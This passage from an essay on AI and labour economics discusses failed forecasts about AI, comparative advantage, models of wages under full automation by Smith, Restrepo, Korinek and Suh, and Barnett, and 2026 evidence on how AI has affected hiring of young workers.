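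| 1965 | Simon: machines will be able to do any work within twenty years | They still can't in 2026 |
| 1997 | Hut: Go may take a hundred years | AlphaGo beat Lee in 2016 |

Simon and Newell named the right task but got the date wrong by thirty years. Simon's later forecast went wrong in another way. His programs had done well on puzzles and proofs, where somebody had already written down the objects and the permitted moves, and he expected the rest of human work to follow. Most jobs aren't laid out like that, and plumbing and cleaning also require a body. Similar optimism is still common. Yascha Mounk recalls that in 2017 someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed at a green field and predicted that robots would be building skyscrapers there within eighteen months.

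### What can be inferred from the record

Some writers think that so many failed predictions should change what we assume about the next task. theahura (2026) argues in *AI is not a normal technology* that the burden of proof has shifted from those who say AI can do something to those who say it can't. Richard Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, also sees a long record of people saying AI will never do things that it then does. He adds that the predicted upheaval in jobs and growth has not followed.

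A record of such predictions is bound to look bad for the doubters, because a claim that machines will never do something can be proved wrong but never confirmed. Suppose that critics in 1965 had listed a hundred tasks that machines would never do, and that machines had since done forty. Every prediction settled so far would have been wrong, but only 40 per cent of all the predictions would have failed. Even that figure would tell us little about the remaining sixty tasks, which are probably harder. People also remember failed predictions better. Hut's remark about Go is famous because AlphaGo won, while few people collect predictions about tasks that machines still can't do, such as plumbing.

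Optimistic predictions have the opposite problem, because they can be proved wrong only if they set a deadline. Simon's did, and it failed in 1985. Nothing could disprove "machines will do everything eventually", so the fact that it hasn't been disproved is not evidence for it either.

The tasks that machines have mastered are also a poor guide to whether they will master the rest, because developers prefer tasks that a computer can score. Tasks that by definition need a human performer would stay beyond machines no matter how much machines improved.

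theahura's case does not rest only on counting past failures. It includes a method, which is to pay people to be recorded doing a task and add the recordings to the next model's training. This has worked often enough to take seriously, and there is no known reason why it should stop at any particular task people care about. But more examples do not always produce the general skill, as KataGo's nine rounds of practice against ring attacks showed. The method also needs tasks that can be recorded, and it is slower where each attempt takes months.

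Turing likewise criticised people who judged all machines by the ones they had seen. He wrote that human affairs are poor material for this kind of generalising, which leads most English children to decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly.

Forecasters have done better with narrower questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which people predicted the best scores AI systems would reach on several tests by the end of 2025. Their median forecast for a set of research-level mathematics problems was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. On a computer security test, they were 20 percentage points too low. They had recent scores to start from, a fixed test and a year or less to wait, none of which was available to people predicting when a machine would do all the work a person can.

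## Comparative advantage, wages and work done by people

Even if Simon's forecast came true and machines could do any work better than people, people might still have jobs because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo used this principle two centuries ago to explain why countries trade. It helps predict which jobs people would do, but it does not determine how much those jobs would pay.

### An hour spent on briefs

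Imagine a law firm with one AI system and one employee. Both can write briefs and review documents.

| | Briefs in an hour | Reviews in an hour | Reviews given up for each brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The AI is 100 times as fast at briefs and 500 times as fast at reviews, so it has the absolute advantage in both. But it gives up ten reviews for every brief it writes, while the person gives up only two. The person therefore has the comparative advantage in briefs.

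If the person moves an hour from reviews to briefs, the firm gains one brief and loses two reviews. The AI can then write one fewer brief, which frees 36 seconds, enough for ten reviews. The firm ends up with the same number of briefs and eight more reviews.

This gain is real but tiny, since the AI could do those eight reviews in 29 seconds. If the firm can rent unlimited AI hours at $2 each, 100 briefs cost $2, or 2 cents each, so it has no reason to pay the person more than 2 cents for an hour spent writing one. That limit rises in proportion to the price of an AI hour.

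| Price of an AI hour | Most the firm would pay for the person's hour of briefs | Most it would pay for an hour of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 2 cents | 0.4 cents |
| $200 | $2 | 40 cents |
| $2,000 | $20 | $4 |

In every row, the person earns five times as much from briefs as from reviews, which is the benefit of following comparative advantage. But the person earns enough to live on only in the last row. Which row applies depends on how much computing power there is and what else people want to use it for.

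### Whether computing power stays scarce

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, thinks that computing power could stay scarce enough to keep people well paid. His 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, which he republished with clarifications in 2026, gives an example. A fixed amount of computing power would produce $1,000 of value in a one-hour medical appointment, and a human doctor would produce $200. If the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it for the appointment would waste $1,000. The human doctor should therefore see the patient, even though the AI would produce five times as much value from the appointment.

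Some readers objected that computing power would become too cheap for this to matter. Smith replied that a richer society always finds more valuable uses for computing power, so the cost of diverting it to a lesser use keeps rising. If income reached $10 million per person, he suggests, rich people would readily pay $300 for a haircut.

The doctor's pay in this example depends on there being more engineering work than the computers can handle. Once they have done all the $2,000 jobs, the next unit of computing power goes to something less valuable. If the least valuable use of that computing power were worth $100, an AI appointment would cost $100, and a human appointment one-fifth as good would be worth about $20.

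In the 2026 version, Smith stresses that high wages are possible but not guaranteed, and that they require some limit on AI that does not also limit people. Chip factories may provide one, because the cost of building them doubles about every four years. Energy and land do not provide such a limit, because people need them too, so he favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of either.

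Recent estimates suggest that supply is growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 and 171 million agents based on leading models at once, or billions based on efficient open models. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about thirteenfold a year since 2023. At that rate, an AI hour that cost $2,000 would cost $2 in less than three years. Smith may be right that new uses will keep computing power expensive, but if writing a brief takes less and less of it, the person's wage could still fall.

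### When the AI writes briefs too

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AI will be able to do all work with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power is limited at any moment but grows without end. Restrepo explains why people and machines would not divide the work for ever. If the law firm left all the briefs to the person, it would have more and more reviews but still only one brief an hour. Clients who need both would have little use for the extra reviews, so the AI would have to write briefs as well. The cost of an AI brief would then limit the price of a human one.

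Restrepo applies this to what he calls bottleneck work, meaning work that must expand if the economy is to keep growing, such as producing energy or advancing science. AI eventually does all such work, though people may do some of it as well. The long-run wage of someone who competes with AI in this way is

wage = *A* × *C*

where *C* is the computing power needed to do the person's most computationally demanding work, and *A* is the output that one more unit of computing power produces. In the law firm, *C* is a hundredth of an AI hour and *A* is $2 an AI hour, which gives 2 cents. People may keep some supplementary work, which the economy can grow without, such as crafts and hospitality. They earn less than the formula gives, since otherwise it would pay to automate their work.

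This differs from Smith's account of the price of computing power. If computing power limits automation, *A* falls as the supply grows and settles at a level above zero. After that, the economy grows by adding computing power, and the value of each unit stays the same. In a version of the model where AI also does science, each unit becomes more productive over time, so by the same formula wages would keep rising. But labour's share of total income goes to zero in Restrepo's basic model, however many people have jobs. He cites estimates that a human brain performs up to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the economy's computers might one day perform 10⁵⁴. At those figures, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in 10²⁶ of the total.

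Restrepo argues that workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AI, because some of them could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to produce. In a competitive economy, they would stay outside the zone only if they earned at least as much outside it. So the wage of 2 cents could not become general unless 2 cents bought as much as an ordinary hour's pay buys now. Individual workers can still lose a great deal when AI learns the last task that only they could do.

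The argument fails if the zone also needs something scarce that AI companies want, such as land.

### A wage collapse before machines can do everything

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into many small tasks and assume machines take them over in order, starting with those that need the least computation. The tasks depend on one another, so a shortage in one holds back the rest. Wages then depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment in capital, which includes computers, robots and factories.

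In their numerical example, machines at first do about 61 per cent of tasks, and there are 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour. A unit of capital and a unit of labour are equally productive at any task that machines can do. If automation advanced but nobody built more machines, the same capital would have to cover more tasks, and workers would crowd into fewer. By their formula, workers stop being scarce when machines can do 82 per cent of tasks. After that, some workers have to return to tasks that machines also do, and competition reduces everyone's wage to what a unit of capital earns. The wage would end up almost two-thirds below its starting level, even though only people could do some of the tasks.

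Investment can prevent or reverse this. Korinek and Suh simulate four possible futures.

| Automation | Wages |
|---|---|
| Machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, without ever finishing | Rise along with output, which grows about 2 per cent a year |
| Machines can do everything after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are up |
| Machines can do everything after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
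| A burst of automation, then slow progress | Collapse, then start to recover in about year 9 |

The main version of the model treats computing power as one more kind of capital that investors can add to. In another version, computing power is scarce at first and earns very high returns. Wages fall while it replaces workers in the newly automated tasks, then rise again. In the end computing power earns no more than any other capital, so the scarcity that Smith relies on is temporary in this model.

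A resource in fixed supply makes things worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add minerals that account for 10 per cent of output to the first scenario in the table, wages peak after about 10 years and workers stop being scarce after 25, even though some tasks always remain for them.

### Wages below the cost of food

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, concentrates on scarce resources. He assumes that AI can replace people in every job and that the number of AIs can grow at least as fast as factories produce the hardware. Infrastructure such as roads and railways would then be scarce in the short run, because it takes much longer to build than hardware, and land and energy would be scarce in the long run.

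The argument uses a standard formula for output:

*Y* = *A L^a K^b W^c*

*Y* is output, *A* is now the level of technology, *L* is labour by people and AI together, *K* is capital and *W* is land. The exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the output that one more worker adds. If *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3 and *c* is 0.1, the formula gives these results.

| What increases tenfold | Wage afterwards, if it was 100 |
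|---|---|
| Labour | 40 |
| Labour and capital | 79 |
| Labour, capital and land | 100 |

Better technology could make up for the shortage of land. In the second row, it would have to improve by about 26 per cent for each tenfold increase in labour and capital. Barnett thinks technology may well improve that fast for years after AI can do every job. But he doubts it can do so for ever, because growth of even 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10¹²⁹, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

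In farming societies, wages could not stay below subsistence for long, because workers starved and the survivors became scarcer. AI systems would remove that floor, since they could go on working for whatever their energy cost. A growing population of them could also bid up the price of land until a person's pay no longer covered the food grown on it. Barnett points out that comparative advantage is compatible with this, because it shows only that both sides gain from trade. He guesses, without using a model, that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

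Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *Life after work* that people could live well on income from investments and other sources even as their wages collapsed. They published it on the blog of their company, Mechanize, which works on automating jobs. Smith and Restrepo treat the ownership of AI as a central problem, since most of the income would go to whoever owns the computers.

### Horses and detection dogs

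Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things, yet their numbers fell steeply once motor vehicles arrived. According to Smith, this happened because horses competed with vehicles for scarce resources. Feed was becoming cheaper, but horses also needed stables on expensive urban land and people to look after them. Suppose a horse cost $10 a day to keep and a van could do its deliveries for $6. The horse might still be better suited to deliveries than to anything else, but its owner would save $4 a day by switching to the van.

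Detection dogs have kept their work because they still have an absolute advantage in part of it. Airports use machines that identify traces of explosives on swabs from bags, but somebody has to choose the bag and take the swab. A dog can walk along a row of suitcases and lead its handler to the right one by scent. If someone built a cheap portable sensor that searched as well as a dog, the dog would be in the horse's position, because its food, training and handler's salary would cost more than its work was worth.

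Unlike horses, people can own vans, learn a different job and vote for laws that protect them. People might therefore fare better than horses did, but none of these advantages comes from being good at a particular task.

### Work that needs a person

Cars did not replace racehorses, because a horse race requires horses. Some human work is similar, in that people want or require a person to do it. The rules of athletics require marathon runners to be human, so a faster machine cannot replace them. Courts want witnesses who were present, whom lawyers can question and judges can punish for lying. The law gives the powers of a judge or a member of parliament to a person. Some patients want company as well as the right treatment.

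Korinek and Suh call work that society reserves for people "nostalgic jobs", and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages rising even if machines could do everything. If people kept 5 per cent of all tasks, workers would be scarce whenever there were more than 19 units of capital for each unit of labour. But Korinek and Suh also report reasons such jobs might not last. If AI judges proved much fairer than human ones, it would become hard to defend leaving verdicts to people, and a robot priest might eventually pass for a human one.

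Restrepo doubts that even care work is safe from automation. He asks whether someone would insist on a human therapist if an AI could do everything the world's best therapists do and was available at any hour. In his view, enough computing power can make up for a missing human touch, though it may be too expensive to be worthwhile. He expects hospitality and live performance to stay with people because of that expense. His conclusion about wages would not hold if customers refused a machine at any price, because he assumes that every kind of work can be done with a finite amount of computing power.

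One way to tell whether a person has a cognitive advantage in such work is to hide who did it. If patients who did not know which therapist was human still did better with the human, that therapist would have a skill that the machine lacked. If they preferred the human only after learning which was which, they would value having a human therapist. Chess spectators clearly value human players in this way, since they watch Magnus Carlsen's games although engines play better moves. A witness's advantage is more like that of a bat's ears, because it comes from having information that others lack, and a security camera in the right place would have the same advantage.

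Tasks that exclude a competitor for being a machine or a person, such as human marathons and tournaments for computer programs, are best left out of a comparison of thinking. On a strict reading, being excluded counts as a characteristic weakness, but then every person has one too. These tasks may still matter a great deal for employment.

### Jobs in 2026

Current employment figures show whether AI has started to replace people, but we cannot yet use them to test predictions about what would happen if machines could do every job. The clearest sign that it has comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. The paper compared occupations by how many of their tasks language models could affect.

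Total employment in their sample grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4 per cent. But for workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 per cent in the rest. Employment of these young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the other jobs. Older workers show no comparable gap.

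The gap comes mainly from firms hiring fewer young people, with little change in how many leave. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that these patterns do not prove that AI caused the gap. Exposed and unexposed jobs had already diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, the gap shrinks when they allow for education, and it is smaller in national surveys.

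Remote work is the main rival explanation, because many of the jobs that AI can affect can also be done from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. When they estimated the effects of AI and remote work together, the effect of remote work on early-career hiring remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply, often until it was indistinguishable from zero.

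A study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York also supports the remote-work explanation. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Young and unemployed?* (2026), it attributes nearly two-thirds of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work, which makes it harder to train new staff. One large technology company hired fewer inexperienced people while its offices were closed and went back to hiring them after it reopened. But the graduate figures run only to 2025, and the gap that Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure has widened since then. The gap also persisted when they tested the remote-work explanation using Lambert and Schindler's own data on which occupations allow remote work. The two groups therefore disagree directly, perhaps partly because Lambert and Schindler measure hires and job advertisements in four countries, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues measure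 employment at a fixed set of American firms.

Two other findings are evidence against large effects so far. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, examined unemployment in June, July and August 2026, when new graduates were looking for work. They found no significant rise compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees, though they did find some link with remote work. NPR's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) describes a study of more than 21,000 American firms by the companies Ramp and Revelio Labs. At the firms that invested most in AI, the number of entry-level employees grew by 12 per cent in the two years after they adopted it. This does not show that AI created the jobs, because growing firms may be more likely both to buy AI and to hire. The study also does not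 show whether competitors hired fewer people.

CBS News' *This is the main reason some college grads are struggling to find work* (2026) reports that American companies had linked nearly 50,000 job cuts to AI so far that year, about 17 per cent of all cuts announced. These figures are hard to interpret because a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway. In the same report, Goldman Sachs analysts estimate that AI has raised the American unemployment rate, then 4.3 per cent, by 0.1 percentage points.

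Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that firms had adjusted hiring rather than base pay. In most of the models of full automation, by contrast, everyone finds work and only wages adjust. If young people in exposed jobs are the first to lose out, average wages could look healthy for some time, because the average leaves out people who never got a job.
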